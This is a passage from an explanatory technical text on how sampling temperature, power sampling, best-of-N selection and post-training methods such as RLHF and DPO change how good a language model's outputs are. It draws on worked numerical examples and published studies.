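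In both examples the model is wrong more than half the time at temperature 1. In the first, the wrong samples give the same answer, while in the second they are spread over many answers. Greedy decoding succeeds if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong answer, even if it is less likely than all of them together. A calculation can go wrong in many ways, so calculation errors are often spread over many answers. Popular misconceptions, such as those in TruthfulQA, produce the same wrong answer.

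Flattening improves the coding example that sharpening made worse, with a temperature of 2 raising the expected score to 0.38. But an actual answer consists of many tokens, and flattening also raises the probability of the thousands of bad candidates at each step, which made GPT-2 incoherent.

A model can also spread its probability over several candidates for the correct step, which is one of the mechanisms Pipis and colleagues propose for looping. They trained small models on an artificial path-finding task. The training examples take the correct next step 70% of the time and return to the start 30% of the time. Returning is easy to learn, but the correct step is one of five branches, and the models had trouble learning which. A model that can't distinguish the branches at all does best in training by splitting the 70% evenly, giving each branch 14%. Returning is then the most likely single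 move, so greedy decoding returns to the start and soon reaches the same choice again. In a mathematical argument, restating a known fact could play the same role as returning to the start.

A higher temperature helps a model stop repeating itself, but it doesn't teach the model the correct next step. The small reasoning models looped much less at high temperature, but their answers were still considerably longer than those of the model they had been trained to imitate. Pipis and colleagues therefore call raising the temperature a stopgap.

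### Playing better chess than the training data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, built a chess program very similar to the one in the professor's blog post, which was supposed to lose to the best of the players it imitated. They trained three 50-million-parameter models on games from Lichess, a free chess server, using only games by players rated below 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training data included the moves and results, but not the ratings, the board or the rules.

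At a temperature of 0.001, which is almost greedy, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, so they played better than anyone in their training data. The model with a limit of 1500 didn't exceed its limit. These ratings use Glicko-2, the system on Lichess, so they aren't directly comparable with tournament players' Elo ratings. Each rating comes from 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three reduced levels.

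Low temperature acts as a majority vote. Suppose two players contribute equally to the training data. One always finds the best of ten moves in the opening and picks at random in the endgame, and the other does the reverse. If half of all positions come from each phase, both players find the best move 55% of the time. In every position, a model that matches this data perfectly gives the best move a probability of 55% (the average of 100% and 10%) and each of the nine others 5%. At temperature 1, the model plays as well as either player. At 0.5, it finds the best move 93% of the time, and with greedy decoding it always does.

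Zhang and colleagues prove two general results along these lines, assuming that every player contributes equally in every position and that the model learns the mixture perfectly:

- At temperature 1, the model can't do better on average than the best player, because its results are an average of all the players' results.
- A low enough temperature beats the best player if, and only if, always choosing the most likely move does.

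The vote therefore works only if the players make different mistakes. If most of them make the same mistake, the vote selects it, as it selected the common wrong answer in the coding example.

The improvement per move was modest. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weaker players lose through occasional blunders, which low-temperature sampling removes by acting like a majority vote over their moves.

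It is less clear why the third model failed to improve on its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stronger players' choices were too similar, and they found that moves did vary less in the data with the higher limit. But they could measure this only in positions that occur often, which excludes most of the middle of the game, and three datasets are too few to establish the cause. They also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to reading questions. They say their experiments show the removal of errors and give no evidence of ideas that a human expert couldn't have had.

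So the professor's prediction failed for two of the three models. He overlooked that the most common move in each position can come from a different group of players, so a program that always plays the most common move need not play like any one of them.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening answers

So far each answer or move has been a single choice. Real answers take many steps, so sharpening each token is different from sharpening the answer as a whole. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that has to add 2 and 2. The model starts by planning 40% of the time and by guessing 60% of the time. It is right 95% of the time after planning and 55% of the time after guessing. The table shows the effect of sharpening these probabilities by raising them to the fourth power, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.25.

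| Path | Unchanged | Each token sharpened | Whole answer sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, right | 38% | 16% | 55% |
| Plan, wrong | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Guess, right | 33% | 58% | 31% |
| Guess, wrong | 27% | 26% | 14% |
| Right in total | 71% | 74% | 86% |

Guessing is the likelier first step, so low temperature makes it likelier still. But the most probable complete answer begins with a plan, because the probability of guessing splits almost evenly between two outcomes. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, state the general rule. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a complete answer $x$, the sharpened distribution over answers, which they call the power distribution, is

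$$\pi_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

Under the power distribution, the weight of a first token is the sum of $p(x)^\alpha$ over all answers $x$ that begin with it. Temperature sampling instead adds up the probabilities of those answers first and then raises the sum to the power $\alpha$. It therefore favours a token that leads to many mediocre answers, while the power distribution favours one that leads to a few very likely answers.

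In 2020, before the idea was applied to reasoning, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues tried sharpening GPT-2's distribution over whole passages. They discarded passages above the probability at which ratings began to fall, but the method still did worse than the ordinary token-by-token rules. They tested it on open-ended writing, where the most probable passage is not especially likely to be good.

### Sampling from a sharpened base model

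Sampling from the power distribution exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate it with Metropolis–Hastings, a standard statistical procedure. The program writes a draft, picks a random point in it, and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It then keeps either the old or the new version by a random rule that favours the more probable one, without checking whether the answer is correct. The program does this rewriting step ten times for each new block of 192 tokens.

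They compared this method, using $\alpha = 4$, to ordinary sampling, sampling at a temperature of 0.25, and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Besides HumanEval, they tested on MATH500, which has 500 competition problems, and GPQA, which has difficult multiple-choice science questions. Phi-3.5-mini had already been trained to follow instructions, so it isn't strictly a base model.

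| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Whole answers sharpened | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
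| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

A base model can evidently do better than its ordinary samples suggest, since changing the sampling method improved its results without any training. Much of the improvement came from simply lowering the temperature, which gave Qwen2.5-7B 13 of the 20.8 points it gained on MATH500. The largest win over reinforcement learning was on programming with Phi-3.5-mini, but it is weak evidence about sharpening because training on mathematics had made that model worse at programming.

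Low temperature didn't help on every test. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 7.05 to 5.29 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to judge responses to general requests. Sharpening whole answers raised the score to 8.59.

Karan and Du's method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, so several groups looked for methods that need less computation. Ji and colleagues considered eight candidates for the next step, generated eight short continuations of each, and weighted the candidates by how probable the continuations were. This was up to about ten times faster than Karan and Du's method and scored as well or better on most tests. Taking the most common final answer among 16 samples is much simpler and sometimes scored higher still. It gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 78.9% on MATH500, against 75.8% for Ji and colleagues' method and 78.5% for reinforcement learning. On a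 model already trained with reinforcement learning, sampling at a temperature of 0.25 lowered the MATH500 score from 49.2% to 41.2%. Ji and colleagues suggest that the training had already sharpened the model's output distribution.

It is also doubtful that these methods work for the reason their inventors gave. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that the methods don't reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computing. Karan and Du's procedure behaved more like a search that simply moves to more probable text. *Power-SMC* (2026) introduced a faster method that develops many candidate answers in parallel and periodically copies the promising ones. When Talwar and colleagues ran it with 64 candidates, all the final answers came from only six different beginnings.

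Training models to match the real power distribution had different effects on different models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 75.4% at low temperature to 78.4% on MATH500, and from 35.1% to 41.0% on GPQA. Phi-3.5-mini gained about two points on MATH500 and nothing on GPQA. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short answers.

The collapse follows from the formula because each additional token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1. A ten-token answer with a probability of 0.8 per token is 18 times as probable as a 100-token answer with 0.95 per token. Sharpening to the fourth power makes the short answer about 100,000 times as probable, even though each token in the long one is more probable. GPT-2 had shown the same fault in 2019, when beam search with 64 or more partial texts favored ending the text immediately. The approximate methods avoid this because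 they never get close enough to their target distribution.

*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports a more favourable result for training. Sampling with 16 candidates raised the untrained model's score by 12.4 points, while training a model towards the power distribution raised it by 11.6 points with a single answer. Running the sampler on the trained model added only 1.6 points more. Developers can therefore get much of the benefit of a compute-heavy sampling method through training, although they then lose the advantage of needing no training.

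Talwar and colleagues also tried a simple selection rule in place of the statistical method. They generated 16 answers in parallel at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. With this rule, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0% on MATH500, against 70.6% with Power-SMC and 63.1% with low temperature alone. On GPQA the rule scored slightly below low temperature, but Power-SMC was only half a point above it. Most of the gain on mathematics seems to come from generating several candidates and keeping the probable ones.

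## How far above its usual output is the best a model can produce?

How far a model's best output exceeds its usual output depends on how many outputs are sampled and whether anyone can recognise the best one. Researchers who sampled models thousands of times found correct answers to problems that those models almost always get wrong. Picking out the correct answers without an answer key was much harder than generating them.

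### How many draws a rare answer needs

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ drawn answers is correct. If each draw is correct with probability $p$ and the draws are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 10% chance of answering correctly on each draw, 16 draws will include at least one correct answer about 81% of the time. If the chance per draw is 0.1%, that falls to about 1.6%. An even chance of getting at least one correct answer takes 7 draws in the first case and 693 in the second.

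The formula applies to a single problem, and putting a whole test's average success rate into it gives too high a result. Take a test with two problems, one that the model solves 10% of the time and one that it solves 0.1% of the time. The average is about 5%, for which the formula gives 56% after 16 draws. The true average is about 42%, because the harder problem has barely moved. Researchers therefore calculate pass@k for each problem first and then take the average. They usually draw more answers than they need, say $N$, and count the correct ones, $C$. A formula from the Codex paper then gives the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain at least one correct one:

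$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

### Ten thousand attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of repeated sampling. It tested models on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of formal proofs, competitive programming problems from CodeContests, and SWE-bench Lite, where the task is to fix real bugs in software projects. The researchers sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem, or 250 on SWE-bench Lite.

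| Model and test | Solved with one sample | Solved with many | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% | 250 |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% | 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% | 10,000 |
| All eight Pythia models, CodeContests | 0% | 0% | 10,000 |

With 250 attempts per problem, a weaker model beat the best system at the time, which solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite in one attempt. Repeated attempts with a weaker model could also be cheaper. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the set for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per problem with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's tests. A programmer fixing a new bug wouldn't have those tests and would need another way to find the working attempt.

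The tests were imperfect. They gave inconsistent results for the same code on 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, although leaving those problems out changed little. In CodeContests, 122 problems came with known Python solutions, and for 35 of those problems the tests rejected at least one solution labelled correct.

The Pythia-160M result needs more caution, because the model is tiny by current standards and on MATH only the final answer counts. If a model that doesn't understand a problem still hits on the right number once in 1,000 guesses, 10,000 guesses will almost certainly include it. To check for lucky guesses, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the right answer to school mathematics problems, and found sound reasoning in 96 of them. Even on the five problems that the model rarely solved, 11 of the 15 solutions were sound, and three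 of the other four belonged to a problem with a wrong answer key. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a much larger model and the problems were easier, so these solutions don't show that Pythia-160M was reasoning.

The gains in the table also arrive slowly. On any one problem, the chance that every draw fails shrinks exponentially as the number of draws grows. Averaged over a test, however, the results of several models follow a power law, which improves much more gradually:

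$$-\log(\text{average pass@}k) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the difference to how much the problems vary in difficulty. Suppose a model's chances of solving the problems on a test are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With one attempt at each, it solves half of them on average. After 16 attempts at each, it still fails on 1 in 17, mostly those where its chance is close to zero. If it had a 50% chance on every problem, it would fail on only 1 in 65,536.

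Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law appears only when a test has enough of these nearly impossible problems, and they found enough of them in the data from the Pythia models. This also lets researchers forecast the results of heavy sampling from fewer draws, by estimating how difficulty is distributed across problems. But the forecast depends on the shape of that distribution for problems the model has hardly ever solved, where there is the least data.

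### Choosing one answer

Best-of-N selects a single answer by drawing $N$ answers from the model and keeping the one a scorer rates highest. The scorer can be a set of software tests, a proof checker, another language model, or a reward model, which is trained to predict a rating.

In the earlier coding example, the gain from drawing more answers depends heavily on how one is chosen. A single draw has an expected score of 0.32. If a perfect judge chooses from ten draws, the expected score rises to 0.85, and it approaches 1 with enough draws. A test that only runs the code doesn't distinguish clear code from clumsy code, so choosing with it gives about 0.72 with ten draws and never more than 0.73. A majority vote over many draws scores lower than a single draw, because the most common answer is wrong.

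When correct answers are rare, a scorer that sometimes accepts wrong answers can accept more wrong ones than correct ones. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is correct, and that a scorer accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Among 100,000 answers, it would accept 100 correct ones and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers would be correct. Drawing more answers would not raise that percentage, because both groups would grow in the same proportion.

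Brown and colleagues saw roughly this on MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried selecting answers by majority vote, with a reward model, and by a vote weighted by the reward model. The largest improvement from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls this shortfall the generation-verification gap and defines it as pass@k minus the success rate after selection. Here the gap is about 57 points at 10,000 samples.

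As in the coding example, voting succeeds only where the most common answer is correct, however many samples there are. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this limit the "modal ceiling". Other scorers can get past it, but they need information that the samples don't contain. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves this with a small example, in which a model chooses among several actions with equal probability and exactly one of them is wrong. Even a million samples would not show which action is wrong, because the model chooses it as often as each of the others.

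Experiments from 2026 found the same gap in other kinds of task:

- *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) drew 16 answers per problem. Of 186 problems that greedy decoding got wrong, 79% had a correct answer somewhere among the 16. One selection method closed 29% of the gap between a majority vote and perfect selection on an older set of hard problems, but only 13% on a set of 441 others.
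- *ScaleDiag* (2026) asked four models to locate things on a computer screen. Perfect selection among eight attempts beat greedy decoding by 5.1 to 11.0 points. The correct location often came up only once or twice in eight attempts, so a rule that chose the centre of the main cluster missed it.

The gain in the screen task is much smaller than the gains from 10,000 samples, partly because eight samples is far fewer and partly because the models tended to repeat their errors. For one model, only 9.2% of the items had both right and wrong attempts, so picking the best attempt could improve the result only on those items.

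Someone could also use less of a fixed budget to draw samples and more to check them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) compares drawing more samples, adding a second model, checking each answer more often, and making the checker stricter. The best split depended on the budget, the models and the checker. Repeated checks have limited benefit because a checker that wrongly accepts an answer once is likely to accept it again. A second model helps less if it fails on the same problems as the first.

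### The coverage principle

Best-of-N can only find answers that the model is likely enough to produce. Coverage is how much probability a model gives to high-quality answers, including rare ones. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether pre-training, whose objective doesn't include quality, produces good coverage.

They measure it with what they call the coverage profile. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that some target, such as the corpus or an expert, answers prompt $x$ with $y$, and let $\hat\pi(y \mid x)$ be the model's probability for the same answer. Then

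$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

The profile is the share of the target's answers that are at least $N$ times less likely under the model than under the target. Despite its name, a lower value is better, because it means the model misses fewer of the target's answers.

In the simplest case, an expert always gives the same good answer to a prompt, so the ratio is 1 divided by the model's probability for that answer. If that probability is $1/N$, best-of-N includes the answer among its $N$ draws about 63% of the time. Success is unlikely if the probability is much lower and almost certain if it is much higher. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfect scorer and a number of draws proportional to $N$, best-of-N falls short of the target's success rate by roughly the value of the coverage profile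 at $N$. A good profile is therefore sufficient for best-of-N to work, and it is also necessary if best-of-N is to work for every task the target can do.

Pre-training minimises forward KL from the corpus to the model, so a natural next step is to ask what a low KL guarantees. For $N$ above $e$ (about 2.72),

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\log(N/e)}$$

where KL covers whole answers. Suppose it is 1. The bound then allows the model to miss up to 56% of the corpus's answers at $N = 16$ and up to 17% at $N = 1{,}000$. Guaranteeing no more than 5% takes an $N$ of about 1.3 billion.

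The bound is weaker for long answers because KL adds up over tokens. A KL from the corpus of only 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over a 1,000-token answer, and the bound then guarantees nothing until $N$ passes about 60,000. If real models were as bad as this bound allows, sampling long solutions would be hopeless.

### Why a better predictor can have worse coverage

KL averages the log of the ratio, while the coverage profile measures how often the ratio is large, so the two can rank models differently. Suppose 10% of a corpus's answers to some prompt are excellent and the rest are ordinary. One model puts half its probability on nonsense and divides the rest between excellent and ordinary answers in the same proportions as the corpus. Another never writes nonsense but gives the excellent answers almost no probability.

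| Source | Ordinary | Excellent | Nonsense | KL | Excellent answer in 16 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0 | 81% |
| Wasteful model | 45% | 5% | 50% | 0.69 | 56% |
| Forgetful model | 99.95% | 0.05% | 0% | 0.44 | 0.8% |

Cross-entropy ranks models in the same order as KL, so it also ranks the forgetful model higher. A user who reads one answer would probably prefer that model too. A developer who plans to draw many answers and keep the best would be better off with the wasteful model. So might a developer planning reinforcement learning, since several earlier studies cited by Chen and colleagues found that best-of-N results indicate how well a model will do after that training.

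They found this reversal in a small path-finding experiment. They trained transformers built like GPT-2 to cross a graph with eight intermediate layers of four nodes each. Most nodes were dead ends, and each graph had four valid paths. The training data showed only one of the four, chosen by a rule about odd and even numbers. The rule worked one way in 90% of the graphs and the opposite way in the other 10%. The prompt contained enough information to tell which version applied, but working it out was too hard for the model to learn.

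In an earlier round of training, both rules had been equally common. As the model then trained on the uneven mixture, KL kept falling, but coverage improved at first and later got worse, because the model could keep lowering its loss by favouring the common rule over the rare one. In a simplified calculation, a model that can't tell the graphs apart and follows each rule half the time has a KL of 0.69 and almost never misses the right path in 16 draws. If it follows the common rule 90% of the time and the rare one 10%, its KL falls to 0.33, but it misses the right path on 1.9% of the graphs.

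Coverage predicted success about as well as KL when the number of draws was small, and better than KL when it was large. Chen and colleagues also tested a way to choose among versions of the model saved during training. For each version, they counted the training answers it made at least $N$ times less likely than each other version did, and they chose the version whose highest count was lowest. This version had a higher pass@N than the one with the lowest KL.

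### What pre-training does for coverage

Their main theorem is more encouraging than the bound. It shows that the model that fits the training data best can have good coverage even when its KL divergence is very large.

Suppose an answer occurs once in 10,000 cases and a model trains on 1,000 examples, none of which contains it. The best fit to those examples gives the answer zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite even though the model misses only 0.01% of the corpus's answers. A model that makes a training example $N$ times less likely than the corpus does loses $\log N$ in its fit to that example. A model that did this often would fit the data badly, so maximum likelihood would not select it. The penalty grows with $N$, which is why the theorem gives better guarantees for the answers that a model would miss most severely.

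A second path-finding experiment agrees with the theorem. With paths of 8, 16 and 24 intermediate layers, KL grew in proportion to path length, while the coverage profile at the end of training stayed about the same. In 5% of the training graphs, the rule was too hard to learn. The model made more errors on each of those graphs when the paths were longer, which raised KL, but the coverage profile counts a missed answer only once, however badly the model misses it.

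The most important assumption behind these results is that the corpus already contains good answers to the task and that they aren't too rare. The theorem is about matching the corpus, and a model can do that perfectly without solving anything that nobody in the corpus has solved. The guarantee is also weaker when good answers are rare. If 10% of the corpus's answers to a task are correct and the model misses 1% of all those answers, it could be missing a tenth of the correct ones.

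The main theorem also assumes that some setting of the model could reproduce the corpus exactly, and that the prompts in later use resemble those in training. The theory treats text as prompts and answers, but real pre-training text doesn't divide neatly into the two. The coverage profile of a commercial model can't be calculated against its training data, because nobody knows the true probabilities behind a web corpus. The evidence that the coverage profile predicts success comes from small models on artificial graphs.

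The theory may be too pessimistic because it measures the probability a model gives to a complete text, whereas a user with a mathematics problem may accept any valid route to the right number. A model can cover the final answer well even if it would rarely write the solution in the corpus.

This partly addresses the earlier concern that a model might lose the rare excellent text in its corpus. Pre-training discourages this, but even a model that matched its corpus perfectly would need many samples to produce an excellent answer that is rare in the corpus.

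### Presence and absence

In *GPT 3* (2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". A failure may come from a bad prompt or unsuitable sampling settings, so he asks whether any prompt works. He compares testing a model to giving a child an IQ test, which the child can easily fail on purpose but can hardly pass by accident.

He gives the example of Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who looked for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong but tested it through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that used a modified version of the model. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it answered half of them correctly.

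The maxim is a good warning against judging a model by one prompt, but both halves need qualifying. A success can be an accident when there are enough attempts. Sixteen random guesses at a four-option question will include the right answer 99% of the time. A correct answer is evidence of knowledge only if it comes up more often than guessing would explain, or if the reasoning behind it is sound. The person choosing the prompt or picking the answer may also have supplied the knowledge.

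Failures count as evidence if the claim being tested is specific. If 16 independent draws all fail, the chance of success per draw could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. If 10,000 fail, it is probably below 0.03%. The Pythia models' complete failure on CodeContests is therefore strong evidence that they almost never solve those problems with that prompt and those settings. It doesn't rule out that another prompt would work, but no experiment could refute the claim that some prompt would.

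Branwen reports reading a few hundred poems by the smallest GPT-2 to find one good one, 50 to 100 by the largest, and three to five by GPT-3 once he had found a suitable prompt. These are one reader's rough estimates. If one poem in five is good, a batch of 16 will include at least one good poem 97% of the time, compared with 15% if one in 100 is good.

In a later essay, *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, he applies the maxim to chatbots. He argues that writers who dismiss language models have mostly seen the default style of post-trained ones, which gives only a lower bound on how well the underlying model can write. This is right, but he also concludes that the underlying model must be much better, because it reaches this level despite training that makes it dull. A lower bound can't support that conclusion, since the model's best answer could be only slightly better than its default.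 Measuring the difference requires sampling many answers under varied prompts and judging each one. Tests can do the judging for code, but fiction needs readers, who would have to go through about a hundred drafts to find the one that the model writes 1% of the time.

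## How does post-training raise the usual output?

Best-of-N needs extra computing time and a scorer for every question. Post-training does most of this computing and scoring in advance. It changes the model's probabilities so that a single draw is more often one of the good answers that the base model gave only occasionally.

### Training on chosen answers

Supervised fine-tuning has the same objective as pre-training, so the ideal fine-tuned model produces each kind of output as often as it appears in the fine-tuning examples, and whoever chooses those examples sets the standard for the model's output.

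Suppose developers collect new answers to the same coding request, of which 80% are clear and 20% are clumsy. On the original corpus, the model that matched the corpus had a cross-entropy of 1.22, and the model that mostly wrote the best answer had 2.11. On the new answers, their cross-entropies are 2.16 and 0.75 respectively, so the objective that favoured common wrong code in pre-training now favours clear code.

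The examples can come from the web, like the pre-training corpus. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 of them. They took 400 from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, using each question's top answer if readers had scored it at least 10. They dropped answers that were very short, very long or written in the first person. They also wrote 200 answers themselves.

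LIMA tested whether filtering its training data mattered by training two smaller models on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers each, one on filtered answers and the other on unfiltered ones. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of both models' responses from 1 to 6, and the model trained on filtered answers scored about half a point higher.

Developers can also get the chosen answers from the model itself. In rejection sampling, they draw several answers to each prompt, score them, and fine-tune the model on the best. In the coding example, picking the best of 10 answers with a perfect judge raised the expected score from 0.32 to 0.85. A model that learned to imitate those best answers exactly would score 0.85 on average with a single draw.

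### Training on comparisons

Fine-tuning needs a good answer to copy. Preference tuning needs only a judgement about which of two answers is better, and it can make bad answers less likely as well as good ones more likely. The version used in RLHF has three steps:

1. Developers draw pairs of answers from the fine-tuned model, and a person or another model picks the better answer in each pair.
2. They train a reward model, which gives every answer a number, to predict those choices.
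3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers likelier and low-scoring ones less likely.

The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, describe the usual one, the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(y)$ is the reward of answer $y$, the chance that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

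$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer with a reward 1 higher wins 73% of the time, and one with a reward 2 higher wins 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the judges' actual choices as likely as possible. Only the difference between two rewards matters, so adding 10 to all of them would not change these percentages.

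Once the reward model exists, the third step can continue without more human judgements. The reward model's scores are predictions of what people would prefer, and the language model learns from the wrong predictions as well as the right ones.

### Training on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program. Suppose the model generates 16 answers to a sum and gets four right. The program gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. A common form of the update subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves 0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The training program then raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to those numbers. The model generates new answers from the changed probabilities,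 and the cycle repeats.

If all 16 answers are wrong, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem in that round. This usually happens when the model solves a problem only once in 1,000 draws. The method therefore depends on the model already giving right answers fairly often, or on the developers drawing a great many answers.

The reward also applies to the whole answer. When a solution ends with the right number, training makes any pointless or mistaken step in it more likely along with the rest, unless solutions containing that step fail more often in other samples.

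### The optimum under a penalty

With nothing to hold it back, training on a reward would end with the model always giving whichever answer scores highest. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, called the reference model. Tajwar and colleagues write the goal for a model $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

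The first term is the expected reward of a single sampled output. The second is the reverse KL penalty, which grows when the model often writes things that the reference model would rarely write. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty.

A short calculation finds the best possible model. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

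where dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Putting this in place of $r(y)$ turns the goal into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Its probability for each answer is the starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, with all the probabilities then rescaled so they sum to 1.

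In the coding example, with the scores as rewards and $\beta = 0.2$, the four multipliers are about 148, 20, 2.7 and 1. The table shows the results for this value of $\beta$ and two others.

| Kind of answer | Start | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 10% | 19% | 73% | 99.9% |
| Correct but clumsy | 20% | 25% | 20% | 0.1% |
| A common wrong answer | 50% | 42% | 7% | under 0.01% |
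| Irrelevant | 20% | 14% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| Expected score | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

At $\beta = 0.2$, a single draw from the trained model scores about as well as the best of ten draws from the original. Always giving the clear answer would score 1, but the penalty for such a large change would be 0.46, leaving 0.54, which is less than the 0.60 the optimum leaves after its penalty.

A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to where it started, and a small one lets the reward dominate. Lambert describes practitioners as spending a "KL budget". They could always get more reward with a smaller $\beta$, but a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the language model from moving far toward such answers. The last column also shows a loss of variety, since nearly all the answers are of one kind.

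The rule multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer, so an answer that the reference model never gives stays at zero probability. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.2$, no answer can become more than about 148 times as likely. An excellent answer that the reference model gives once in 100,000 draws would still appear less than 0.15% of the time.

If the reward comes from the test that only runs the code, the optimal policy writes correct code 98% of the time, up from 30%, but clumsy code is still twice as common as clear code.

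Sharpening a model's output by sampling fits the same formula. If the reward is the log of the model's own probability for the answer, the optimum is the power distribution with $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$. The sharpening experiments at $\alpha = 4$ therefore had the same target distribution as training with that reward and $\beta = 1/3$. Unlike the judge's scores, that reward adds no information from outside the model, so in the coding example it would favour the common wrong answer.

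### Training on pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same calculation in reverse. The rearranged formula gives the reward for which any model would be the optimum. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, so $\beta \log Z$ cancels. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$,

$$r(y_w) - r(y_l) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

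Everything on the right comes from the two language models, so developers can put this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model directly to predict the judges' choices. They don't need a separate reward model, and they don't sample new answers during training.

In the coding example, with $\beta = 0.2$, the right-hand side for clear against clumsy code is $0.2 \log(0.727/0.10) - 0.2 \log(0.197/0.20)$, or 0.4, which matches the gap between their scores of 1 and 0.6. But because the formula contains only a difference, training can also satisfy it by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further.

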